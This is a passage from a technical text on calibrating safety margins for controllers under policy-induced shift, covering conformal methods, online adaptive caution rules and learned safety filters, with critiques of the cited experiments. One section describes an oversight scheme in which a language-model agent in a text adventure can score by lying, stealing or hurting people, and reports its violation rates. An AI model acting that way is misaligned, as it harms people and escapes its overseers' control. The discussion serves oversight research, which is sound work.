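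Ten-fold cross-validation needs only ten networks, each trained on 90 rollouts and tested on the other ten. These networks tend to have slightly larger errors than one trained on all 100, so the margin is usually a little too cautious. As with any other split, no rollout can be divided between training and test data.

Cross-validation also depends on how the data are split. When Bu and colleagues tried 200 random divisions of their Walker2d runs into eight groups, the estimated saving ranged from 72,581 to 444,109 steps. Leave-one-out has only one possible split, which gave 444,109 steps. It requires refitting the threshold 64 times, but for a single threshold this takes almost no computing.

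Leave-one-out can mislead an engineer who is judging whether a score predicts failure. Bu and colleagues tested the share of inactive units in the critic as a warning sign. It ranked a failing run above a surviving one in 53% of pairs, about the same as chance, but under leave-one-out this fell to 38%. Leaving out a failing run lowers the failure rate among the remaining runs from 31 in 64 to 30 in 63, while leaving out a surviving run raises it to 31 in 63. If the score is useless, the model's prediction for the left-out run is close to this rate, so it gives failing runs a slightly lower risk than surviving ones.

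## When the threshold changes the behaviour it was measured on

The margin is part of the policy, so changing it changes the policy even if the neural network is frozen. Suppose an engineer logs rollouts of the braking car without a margin, and the quantile rule gives 2.00 m. With that margin, the car brakes earlier and drives slowly through traffic it used to pass at speed, and other drivers cut in ahead of it. The logged rollouts contained few such situations, and the forecast may be worse in them. If she logs new rollouts with the 2.00 m margin, the rule may give 2.60 m, but using that margin would change how the car drives again.

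The problem is circular because the margin determines the policy, which determines the rollouts used to set the margin. Changing the controller or its threshold changes the distribution of rollouts, which is called policy-induced shift. This shift breaks exchangeability, so the quantile rule's guarantee applies to the policy that produced the log but not to the policy that uses the margin.

### A safe log and an unsafe controller

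Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a small example in which a log with no violations leads to a controller that always fails. The state is one number, x, which we can picture as a cart's distance from a cliff edge. The cart is safe as long as x isn't negative. The controller chooses a velocity u, and its model predicts that x will change at the rate u. The real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the cart moves opposite to the predicted direction.

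The calibration policy always chooses u = −0.3. According to the model, this drives the cart towards the edge, but in reality the cart moves away from it, so every calibration rollout is safe. Each rollout starts at a random x₀ between 0 and 1 and lasts 2 time units. Its score is the largest gap between the real and the predicted rate of change:

rollout score = largest value of (2 + x)|u|

The cart keeps moving away from the edge, so the gap is largest at the end of the rollout, where

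score = 0.3 × (1 + (1 + x₀)e^0.6)

The scores are spread evenly between 0.85 and 1.39. With α = 10%, the margin is 1.34, the score for x₀ = 0.9. This is the exact quantile, as if the log were infinitely long, so sampling error does not affect the results below.

The new controller uses this margin in a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. The controller may choose only actions under which h falls no faster than γh, where γ is a positive constant. The cart may therefore approach the edge quickly from far away, more slowly from nearby, and not at all once it is there. In the example, h is simply x. If the model's prediction can be wrong by as much as the margin r, the condition becomes

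u + γx ≥ r

With γ = 0.5 and r = 1.34, the action closest to −0.3 that satisfies this is u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which is between 0.84 and 1.34 for every starting state. This action sends the cart over the cliff, although the model predicts that it will take the cart safely inland. Even from the furthest starting point, x₀ = 1, the cart reaches the edge after 0.63 time units, so the new controller fails in every rollout. Its scores all lie between 2.68 and 2.73, about twice the margin that should have covered 90% of them.

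A stricter target would raise the margin and send the cart over the edge sooner. Without a margin, the same controller would never choose a positive u inside the safe region, and every rollout would be safe. A margin helps only if the actions it makes the controller choose are actually more cautious. An engineer would soon notice a model with the wrong sign, but a milder form of the problem is more plausible. In many systems, the model's error grows with the size of the correction, so a controller that corrects more strongly needs a larger margin than the one estimated from the log.

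### Adding an allowance for the change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by limiting how much the scores can rise when the policy changes. They assume a known constant κ such that, for rollouts from the same starting state, changing the margin from r to r′ changes the score by at most κ|r′ − r|. The engineer logs rollouts with the current margin and computes their quantile, Q. The new margin must then satisfy

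new margin ≥ Q + κ × |new margin − current margin|

The last term is the allowance for policy-induced shift. It depends on the new margin, which is still unknown, but if κ is below 1, the smallest solution has a simple form:

- if Q is below the current margin, new margin = (Q + κ × current margin)/(1 + κ)
- otherwise, new margin = (Q − κ × current margin)/(1 − κ)

Suppose κ = 0.3 and the measured quantile Q is 1.20 m. If the current margin is 2.00 m, the new one is (1.20 + 0.60)/1.3 = 1.38 m. The engineer can't lower it all the way to 1.20 m because a change of 0.62 m could raise the scores by 0.18 m. If the current margin is 1.00 m, the new one is (1.20 − 0.30)/0.7 = 1.29 m, which includes an allowance of 0.09 m above the quantile. She then logs a new batch of rollouts with the new margin and repeats the calculation. The allowance shrinks as the margin changes less from one batch to the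 next.

A larger κ makes upward steps much larger. At κ = 0.8, the margin rises from 1.00 m to 2.00 m, even though the quantile was only 0.20 m above the current margin. At κ = 1 or more, an upward step has no solution, because each extra centimetre of margin could raise the scores by at least a centimetre. This applies to the cart, because its score under the new controller is exactly 2r when it starts at the edge, so κ is at least 2. The repair therefore doesn't work for the cart, the example that motivates it, though an engineer who knew κ would find out that no upward step is valid.

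### Where κ comes from

The constant κ is calculated from several Lipschitz constants, each of which limits how fast a function can change. If a function's Lipschitz constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The calculation needs Lipschitz constants for the real dynamics, for the model, and for the controller's action as a function of the state and the margin. The constant for the real dynamics is hard to obtain because the engineer doesn't know those dynamics, which is why she uses a margin.

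Two rollouts that start together under slightly different controllers can also drift apart, and a gap between them can cause a larger gap later. The resulting bound contains the factor

(e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ

where T is the length of a rollout and Λ combines the sensitivity of the dynamics with that of the controller. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. If Λ is 0.6 per second, e^(ΛT) is about 37 for a six-second rollout and about 1,300 for twelve seconds.

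Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this can be very conservative for long rollouts. They suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, though this loses some confidence. The method also requires that the controller can find an action satisfying the safety condition in every state, and that the rollouts stay within a bounded region for every margin considered. Collisions are also difficult to handle because they change a robot's motion too abruptly for any moderate Lipschitz constant to describe.

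The guarantee for each new margin comes with a stated confidence, and it doesn't depend on the margins ever settling down. For the sequence to converge, κ has to be smaller. Leaving sampling error aside, each update multiplies the limit on the distance from the ideal margin by

2κ/(1 − κ)

This is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.3 it is 6/7, and the final margin can still be wrong by up to ten times the error in the measured quantiles.

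### Results for a pendulum, a maze and a quadcopter

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compare their update with three simpler rules in simulation. The first uses no margin, the second calibrates only once, and the third recalibrates in every episode (here, a batch of rollouts followed by an update) but adds no allowance.

The first task is to stabilise a pendulum, with a target of 10% and 200 calibration rollouts per episode. All three calibrated margins were between 0.527 and 0.529, and all 100 test rollouts were stable with each margin, compared with 36% without one. Policy-induced shift hardly matters here. The researchers expected the margin from a single calibration to do well, since earlier work had used this task to demonstrate that approach.

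In the second task, a robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles, and its real direction of travel deviates from the model near each of them. These are the results after 20 episodes, on 500 test rollouts per method:

| Method | Margin | Rollouts with all errors within the margin | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
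| Recalibrated with allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Calibrating only once fell far short of the 90% target, so the policy-induced shift was fairly large, but the shift caused no violations. Keeping the model error within the margin is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because an error larger than the margin may point in a harmless direction or occur far from any obstacle.

The difference between the last two rows probably doesn't come from the allowance. The margin with the allowance settled within about two episodes. Once the margin stops changing, the allowance is almost zero, so the two rules should give nearly the same margin. With 200 rollouts and 95% confidence, the formula selects the 198th smallest score, which should cover close to 99% of new rollouts with or without the allowance. The 87.2% would make sense if the simpler rule had used a lower quantile.

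The third task is a simulated quadcopter that must fly through a corridor between wide columns. Here, policy-induced shift made the margin too large. With a large margin, the quadcopter keeps stopping in front of areas the controller doesn't let it enter, and the model predicts sudden stops badly. A margin computed from this jerky flying was 0.671, and the quadcopter got stuck when it used that margin. After repeated updates, the margin was small enough for the quadcopter to get through consistently while keeping its distance from the columns.

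The guarantee's assumptions fit these experiments poorly. The values of κ were 0.8 for the pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for the quadcopter, so only the maze meets the condition for convergence, although the pendulum's margin settled too. κ is listed as a setting, with no calculation from Lipschitz constants. For the maze, such a calculation could hardly give 0.3, because the controller steers towards the goal with a gain of 0.6 per second and a rollout lasts 12 seconds, which puts the factor e^(ΛT) at 1,300 or more. The experiments therefore support repeated recalibration as a practical method, but they don't test a margin with a proven guarantee. Even with a valid κ, the 5% chance of error would apply to each episode separately, so about one margin in 20 could miss its target.

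### A pedestrian who reacts to the car

The update rule comes from earlier work on driving near people. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that plans a path around a pedestrian. A simple forecast assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking at a constant velocity, and the planner treats everything within a certain radius of the forecast, the margin, as occupied. But the pedestrian also moves away as the car gets closer, so changing the radius changes the car's path, which changes how the pedestrian moves.

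Unlike in the cart example, the shift here is in someone else's behaviour. The remedy is the same, except that κ must include how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car. The paper also describes a more exact alternative to the two formulas. A search program proposes a radius, computes the car's path with that radius, measures how far the path differs from the current one, and checks whether the radius covers the possible change in the pedestrian's behaviour. This gives the smallest valid radius, but the planner has to run many times for each update.

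The driving method needs a starting radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that one can typically choose a radius large enough for any policy the car might use. This is reasonable for a pedestrian, whose walking speed limits how wrong the forecast can be, but not for the cart on the cliff, where a larger margin is more dangerous. The later paper drops the requirement and allows an unsafe first margin, with a guarantee only from the next update onwards.

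In a simulation with 1,000 rollouts per episode and a 10% target, the radius and the cost of the car's path settled after a few episodes. The share of rollouts in which the car kept its distance was above the target throughout. But κ was sometimes above 1, so the researchers estimated it locally and treated it as a setting to tune. They acknowledge that this departs from their theory.

### Limiting how far the actions can change

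Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid Lipschitz constants by using something the controller knows exactly, the probability with which it chooses each action. They start from a safe policy, whose violation rate is known to be within the target, and an optimised policy that may earn more reward but that nobody has tested. They then build a compromise between the two:

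probability of an action ∝ min(optimised probability, β × safe probability)

The cap β limits how much more often the new policy can take an action than the safe policy does. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the optimised policy.

Suppose a car has to decide whether to overtake a slower vehicle. The safe policy overtakes 2% of the time, and the optimised policy 50% of the time. With β = 5, the formula gives overtaking a weight of 0.10 and staying behind a weight of 0.50. After rescaling, the car overtakes in 17% of cases.

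To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's log. Suppose the log has 1,000 decisions, and four of the 20 overtaking manoeuvres ended in a violation. At β = 5, the new policy overtakes about 8.3 times as often as the safe one, so each logged overtaking manoeuvre counts 8.3 times. The method also adds one imaginary violation with the largest weight, to allow for the next, unknown case. The estimated violation rate is

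(4 + 1) × 8.3 / (1,000 + 8.3) = 4.1%

The engineer starts with a small β and raises it as long as the estimate stays within the target. For a 5% target, she can raise β to about 6.3, at which the car overtakes in 20% of cases. The estimate for the optimised policy itself is 12.2%.

The guarantee is an average one and is slightly weaker than the target. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

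α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, on average and in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. With a 5% target, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the limit is 6.9%. The proof also uses exact weights, which are too slow to compute after several rounds, so the experiments use approximations.

The method works only if the safe policy sometimes takes the actions that the new policy prefers. The cart's log contains only u = −0.3, so reweighting it can't predict what happens at u = 1.34. Long rollouts are also difficult because their weights soon become extreme. The method is therefore best suited to single decisions in situations that don't depend on earlier actions.

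None of the three main experiments controls a robot. The first tests only the calibration step, by filtering false claims out of a language model's medical answers. Stricter filtering also removes true claims, so it doesn't always lower the share of false claims among those that remain. The method still kept the average share over 25 random splits of the data at or below every target, and it kept at least as many true claims as its competitors, including Learn-then-Test. Part of this advantage comes from the method's weaker guarantee, since Learn-then-Test's guarantee applies to the specific calibration set used.

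In the second experiment, a program chose which data to collect next from three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aerofoils and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial constraint that was likely to forbid the most informative data points. Their method kept the violation rate at its 20% target while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without any control.

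The third experiment used a small language model to propose sequences in a test problem that imitates protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Limiting this share to somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best sequence found, because the program wasted fewer evaluations. Such a high limit is acceptable here because an infeasible proposal on a computer harms nobody, but it would be far too high for collisions.

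### Five safety filters on a simulated highway

The study by Tabbara and colleagues shows what policy-induced shift might look like when an engineer calibrates only once. Their simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle without hitting an oncoming one or leaving the road. Its nominal controller drives straight at a steady speed regardless of the other two vehicles. A learned fallback takes over whenever the learned safety value of the next state is no greater than the margin.

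They trained five such value functions with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Each has its own fallback. The calibration states came from rollouts with a margin of zero. From each state, they simulated what happened when the fallback took over, and scored only overestimates:

score = max(0, predicted safety value − value the fallback achieved)

The quantile of 10,000 such scores became the margin. The car then drove with this margin, and so no longer with the policy that had produced the calibration states. These are the results for α = 6%, with 50 trials per filter:

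| Filter | Margin | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Model 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | none | 46% |

All five filters were better than no filter, but the larger a filter's margin, the higher its violation rate. This ordering would occur by chance only once in 120 times. Tabbara and colleagues also tried other values of α for each model, and violations didn't fall steadily as α became stricter.

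They suggest two reasons: the small number of trials and policy-induced shift. The fallbacks were trained on rollouts in which they took over only when the nominal controller was about to get into trouble. With a large margin, a fallback takes over while the other vehicles are still far away. It has rarely been in such situations, so it may steer badly.

Model 2's large margin could well be causing its violations, but the table isn't strong evidence for this. The margin measures how much a value function overestimates its own fallback, so a poorly trained model automatically gets a larger one. Model 2 may simply have had the worst fallback, in which case it would have failed more often at any margin. Tabbara and colleagues go too far when they write that model 2's excessive conservatism resulted in its 22% violation rate. They could have tested this by running model 2 with a margin of zero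 and with several larger ones, for several hundred trials each. If the violation rate stayed near 22% throughout, the margin would not be the cause.

Small samples explain only some of the pattern. If the true violation rate is 5%, the difference between two settings with 50 trials each has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so we should expect the measured rate to rise and fall by a few points as α changes. Models 1, 3, 4 and 5 had between one and four violations each, and those differences could also be due to chance. The difference between model 2, with 11 violations, and model 3, with one, is harder to attribute to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for their violation rates are roughly 12% to 36% and 0% to 11%.

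A violation rate of 22% also doesn't contradict the 6% target, even without any shift, because the target limits how often the margin is too small for a single random state, and a trial can last 200 steps.

Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five filters. The car follows the nominal controller as long as the next state counts as safe under at least one model after that model's margin is subtracted. Otherwise, the fallback with the highest adjusted value takes over. The combined filter had two violations in 50 trials when the car could change fallbacks at every step, and three when it had to keep the same fallback until the danger had passed. It did about as well as the best single filter, without requiring anyone to know in advance which filter that was. But choosing the most optimistic of five estimates weakens the guarantee. If each estimate is too high in up to 6% of states, the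 highest could be too high in up to 30%.

### Testing the policy that will be deployed

Tabbara and colleagues base their final safety claim on a second stage of testing rather than on the calibrated margin. They freeze the complete policy, including the margin, run it from N new starting states, and count the k rollouts with a violation. These rollouts come from the policy that will be deployed, so no policy-induced shift remains. The claim's validity also doesn't depend on whether the margin was too small, too large or calibrated on the wrong data.

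They express the result as

probability of a safe rollout ~ Beta(N − k, k + 1)

Taken literally, this treats the safety of a fixed policy as random. The policy has one true violation rate, and only k varies from one test to the next. Their proof also sets the conformal error level after counting the violations, the mistake that Coppola and Mazo found in similar work. The formula is still useful because its 5% quantile equals the 95% confidence Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the probability of a safe rollout. For two violations in 50 rollouts, this limit is 87.9%, so the engineer can claim a violation rate of at most 12.1%, even though she measured 4%.

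The test is valid only for the policy as tested. If the engineer sees the two violations, raises the margin slightly and keeps the 87.9%, she is again relying on a figure measured on the old policy's behaviour. She has to test the new version on new rollouts, with the usual correction for repeated attempts.

This second stage is a better basis for a safety claim than a calculated allowance for most engineers with a good simulator, because it doesn't require κ, action probabilities or a model of how pedestrians react. They can recalibrate the margin a few times without any allowance until it stops changing, then freeze the policy and test it. A single new rollout would have exposed the problem with the cart on the cliff.

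On a physical robot, even the first tests of the new margin are real runs, and a violation does real damage. This makes it more useful to have a limit on the effect of the change in advance, even a rough one. The engineer can also change the margin in small steps and log some rollouts at each step, so that a sudden rise in the scores appears before the margin has changed much.

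## Adjusting the threshold during operation

Instead of freezing the threshold and testing it, an engineer can let the controller keep correcting it while it runs. After each step, the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates its level of caution:

new caution = caution + μ × (loss − α)

The caution could be the braking car's margin, and μ is the step size. With α = 5% and μ = 0.05, a violation raises the caution by 0.0475 and a step without one lowers it by 0.0025. Nineteen steps without a violation therefore cancel one violation, and the caution stays level only if violations occur at the target rate of one step in 20.

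The rule does not require a calibration set or exchangeable data. It also works under policy-induced shift, because the losses always come from the controller's current behavior.

### Adding up the updates

Over T steps, the caution changes by μ times the sum of all the differences (loss − α). Rearranging this gives

average loss = α + (final caution − initial caution)/(μT)

This is simple bookkeeping and holds for any sequence of events. It limits the average loss only if the caution can't rise forever, so the rule needs a condition: there must be a safe level of caution at or above which the loss is at most α. Once the caution reaches that level, it stops rising. A single update adds less than μ, so the caution never exceeds the safe level by more than μ, and

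average loss ≤ α + ((safe level − initial caution)/μ + 1)/T

If the caution starts 1 below the safe level and μ = 0.05, the bracket is 21. With a 5% target, the average loss after 1,000 steps is at most 5% + 21/1,000, or 7.1%. The limit is 26% after 100 steps and 5.2% after 10,000. At any time, the controller may have had up to 21 more violations than the target allows.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version in which the safe level may need K steps to take effect, as when a fast car needs time to stop. K then replaces the 1 in the formula. With K = 30, the limit after 1,000 steps rises to 10%.

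The condition can fail even for a robot that stands still. In the simulations, which used recordings of real pedestrians, people sometimes ran into a robot that had stopped, and no amount of caution by the robot would have prevented those collisions.

### From forecasts to decisions

The rule comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which adjusts the target used in the quantile rule instead of adjusting the margin directly. Each error lowers this working target, which increases the margin. If the working target falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next forecast can't fail, which gives the rule a built-in safe level. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

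Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed target failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's error rate stayed near 10% over two-year windows. They show results for four stocks, which they chose because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

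The caution rule can become unsafe during long periods without violations because the caution keeps falling. In the example, it would fall by 25 after 10,000 steps without a violation, and it would take more than 500 violations to restore it. The bound permits this. Engineers can prevent it by keeping the caution at or above zero. The upper bound still holds because this floor can only add caution.

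Lekeufack and colleagues extend the rule from forecasts to decisions. In one simulation, a robot crosses a busy area, and the rule adjusts how much weight the robot's planner gives to keeping away from people. The robot collided with someone at a step size of 50, but at step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000 it reached its goal without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that used adaptive conformal inference to draw safety zones around people took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every setting. The evidence is weak because every robot made the same crossing from the same starting point.

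The rule's target in this simulation was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. A planner that ignored people met this target, with an average distance of 4.1 m, but still collided. Satisfying a bound on an average therefore does not rule out collisions.

Another of their simulations suits the rule better. A robot grabs items from a conveyor belt, and the rule adjusts the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at 5%. Over 1,000 runs, it did as well as a version that was given the right speed from the start. Failed grasps are frequent and easy to count, and they do little harm, so the controller can learn from them.

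### When a learned filter should take over

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies the method of Gibbs and Candès to a safety filter called ACoFi. A neural network predicts the safety value after the task policy's next action. One step later, the new camera image allows a better estimate, and the filter records by how much the prediction was too high. Its margin is a quantile of all the overestimates so far, and each overestimate larger than the margin makes the filter use a higher quantile. The fallback takes over when the predicted value minus the margin is too low.

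The first test used a Dubins car, a simple simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The network had learned from a car that moved predictably, and some tests added random changes in speed or steering. These are averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps, with α = 20%:

| Random changes | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
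|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in every case, but it used the fallback at least 40% more often, so a stricter fixed threshold might have done equally well.

The second test is more convincing. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard simulated tasks, a car had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps:

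| Controller | Unsafe steps | Fallback steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 50% | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 20%, ACoFi had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold, with slightly fewer interventions and about as many goals reached. Both filters were very conservative, though, and the car reached about 80% fewer goals with either one than with no filter.

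Both tables classify a step as unsafe if the learned safety value is too low; they do not count collisions. The network that guides the filter is therefore also used to evaluate it. If the network fails to detect an obstacle both before and after a step, the two estimates agree and the filter records no error.

The guarantee also depends on the network's safety values, and it limits only how often the filter's lower bound on the next value is wrong. In the long run, the task policy can cause unsafe steps, as measured by the network, in at most a share α of all steps. With α = 20%, this limit is very loose for the Dubins car, which had unsafe values at only 2.5% to 3.3% of steps without any filter, so the guarantee can't explain why ACoFi did better there.

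### Making severe violations count for more

If the loss is always 0 or 1, the rule reacts to a near miss exactly as it does to a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". In their version, the loss is zero if the forecast error is within the margin. Otherwise,

loss = 1 + β × severity

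where severity runs from 0, if the system is still within its safety limits, to 1 for the worst possible violation. In the long run, violations occur in at most a share α of steps, and the average severity per step is at most α/β. With α = 5%, β = 4 and a step size of 0.05, a violation of severity 0.5 has a loss of 3. Its effect takes 59 quiet steps to wear off, compared with 19 for a harmless forecast error.

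Wu and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems, with tasks that deliberately rewarded leaving the safe region. At the same α, their rule had fewer violations and a lower average severity than the standard one on all four. But weighting by severity also makes the rule stricter overall, so the same α doesn't mean the same conservatism. These are results for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley:

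| Rule | Target α | Steps with a violation | Average severity | Task cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 0.376% | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.079% | −1.91 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.023% | −1.94 |

The standard rule with a 1% target was better on all three measures than the cost-aware rule with a 10% target, so on this task an engineer could have got the same benefit by choosing a stricter α. The evidence for faster recovery is better in an example from another system, the Van der Pol oscillator. After its dynamics changed, the cost-aware rule had one violation and the standard rule had ten, though this is one selected stretch of a run.

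### Overseeing a language-model agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same update to supervise AI agents. In their main example of a sequential task, a language model plays a text adventure in which it can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting people. Five calls to a weaker model score each possible action on different ethical questions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

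usefulness − caution × penalty

The loss measures ethical violations that the agent could have avoided. In ten runs of 100 steps, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The agent earned about as much reward with the 15% target as without oversight (55.5 and 54.0), but only 39.5 with the 5% target. Always taking the safest action earned 35.0. In a second experiment, on software repair, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed close to the target.

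The observed violation rate is closer to the target than the theory guarantees for such short runs. With the step size of 0.1 used in these runs, a 5% target and a safe level 1 above the starting value, the bound on the violation rate after 100 steps is 16%. The safe level could be much higher if the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, because ruling out that action would then require a very large penalty weight.

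Overman and Bayati also prove that late feedback weakens the bound. If each loss reaches the controller up to D steps late, D is added to the 21 in the earlier example. A delay of up to 50 steps therefore raises the bound after 1,000 steps from 7.1% to 12.1%.

### Learning only after the damage

The main objection to the rule is that it needs losses to learn from. In the example with a 5% target, the controller could have 22 violations in a row before its caution reaches the safe level. This may be acceptable for dropped parts on an assembly line, but not for injured pedestrians. A stricter target doesn't help at first, because the allowance of 21 extra violations doesn't depend on α. With a 0.1% target, the limit is still 2.2% after 1,000 steps and falls to 0.2% only after 21,000. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

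Bursts can also recur. After those 22 violations, 418 steps without a violation bring the caution back to zero, and another 22 violations in a row become possible. If this cycle repeats forever, the average violation rate is exactly 5%.

The step size also has to be tuned, and the bound is a poor guide for choosing it. With μ = 2, one violation raises the caution from zero to nearly twice the safe level, and 19 steps without a violation bring it back to zero. The controller swings between far too little caution and far too much, yet the bound after 1,000 steps improves to 5.15%. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. In their theory, the best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which the engineer doesn't know in advance. Choosing it on validation rollouts brings back selection bias.

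The most useful defense of the method is that the loss can measure near misses, hard braking or forecast errors, which are common enough to learn from, instead of accidents. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) takes this approach to avoiding collisions among moving agents, with a bound on prediction errors. But the bound then applies to the proxy, so the engineer needs separate evidence that fewer near misses mean fewer collisions.

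The engineer can also start with more caution. If the caution starts at the safe level, the limit after 1,000 steps is 5.1% and the initial burst disappears. However, 400 quiet steps can reduce the caution to zero, so a permanent floor protects better. The engineer could set this floor with the quantile rule and let the online rule only add to it.

A verified fallback would make each intervention safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that this requires the fallback to reach, from the current state and without failing on the way, a region where it can keep the system safe indefinitely. If it can do this now, it can still do it after one more step under its control. The remaining danger is that the filter mistakenly accepts even one action from which the fallback can't recover. ACoFi's fallback is learned and has no such proof.

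### Reacting to signs of change

A controller can also tighten its threshold before any loss occurs, when its surroundings start to change. The capacity threshold for shifting traffic works this way, and so does part of a newer method by Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. It gives each rollout a budget for safety cost, which depends on how close the car gets to other vehicles, and allows an action only if its cost is at most

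limit = (unspent budget / steps left) × g

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.10 in light traffic. If the car has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit is 0.04, and a sudden increase in traffic with g = 0.5 lowers it to 0.02. The method therefore reacts both to warning signs and to costs already incurred. The budget can also make the limit too permissive, since a car that has used none of it with ten steps left has a limit of 1.0, ten times the initial one.

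In four simulated driving tasks with different amounts of change in traffic, adding a shield to the learned policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the warning signs, or whether a fixed limit would have done as well. The smallest distance to other vehicles or road boundaries also fell in all four tasks, which is surprising because the shield works by limiting how close the vehicle gets to them.

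Warning signs can prevent the first accident only if they precede danger. The long-run bound also doesn't cover a threshold that depends on them alone. An engineer can combine warning signs with the online rule by using the rule to set a minimum level of caution and adding more when traffic changes. The bound still holds because its condition covers every level of caution above the safe one.
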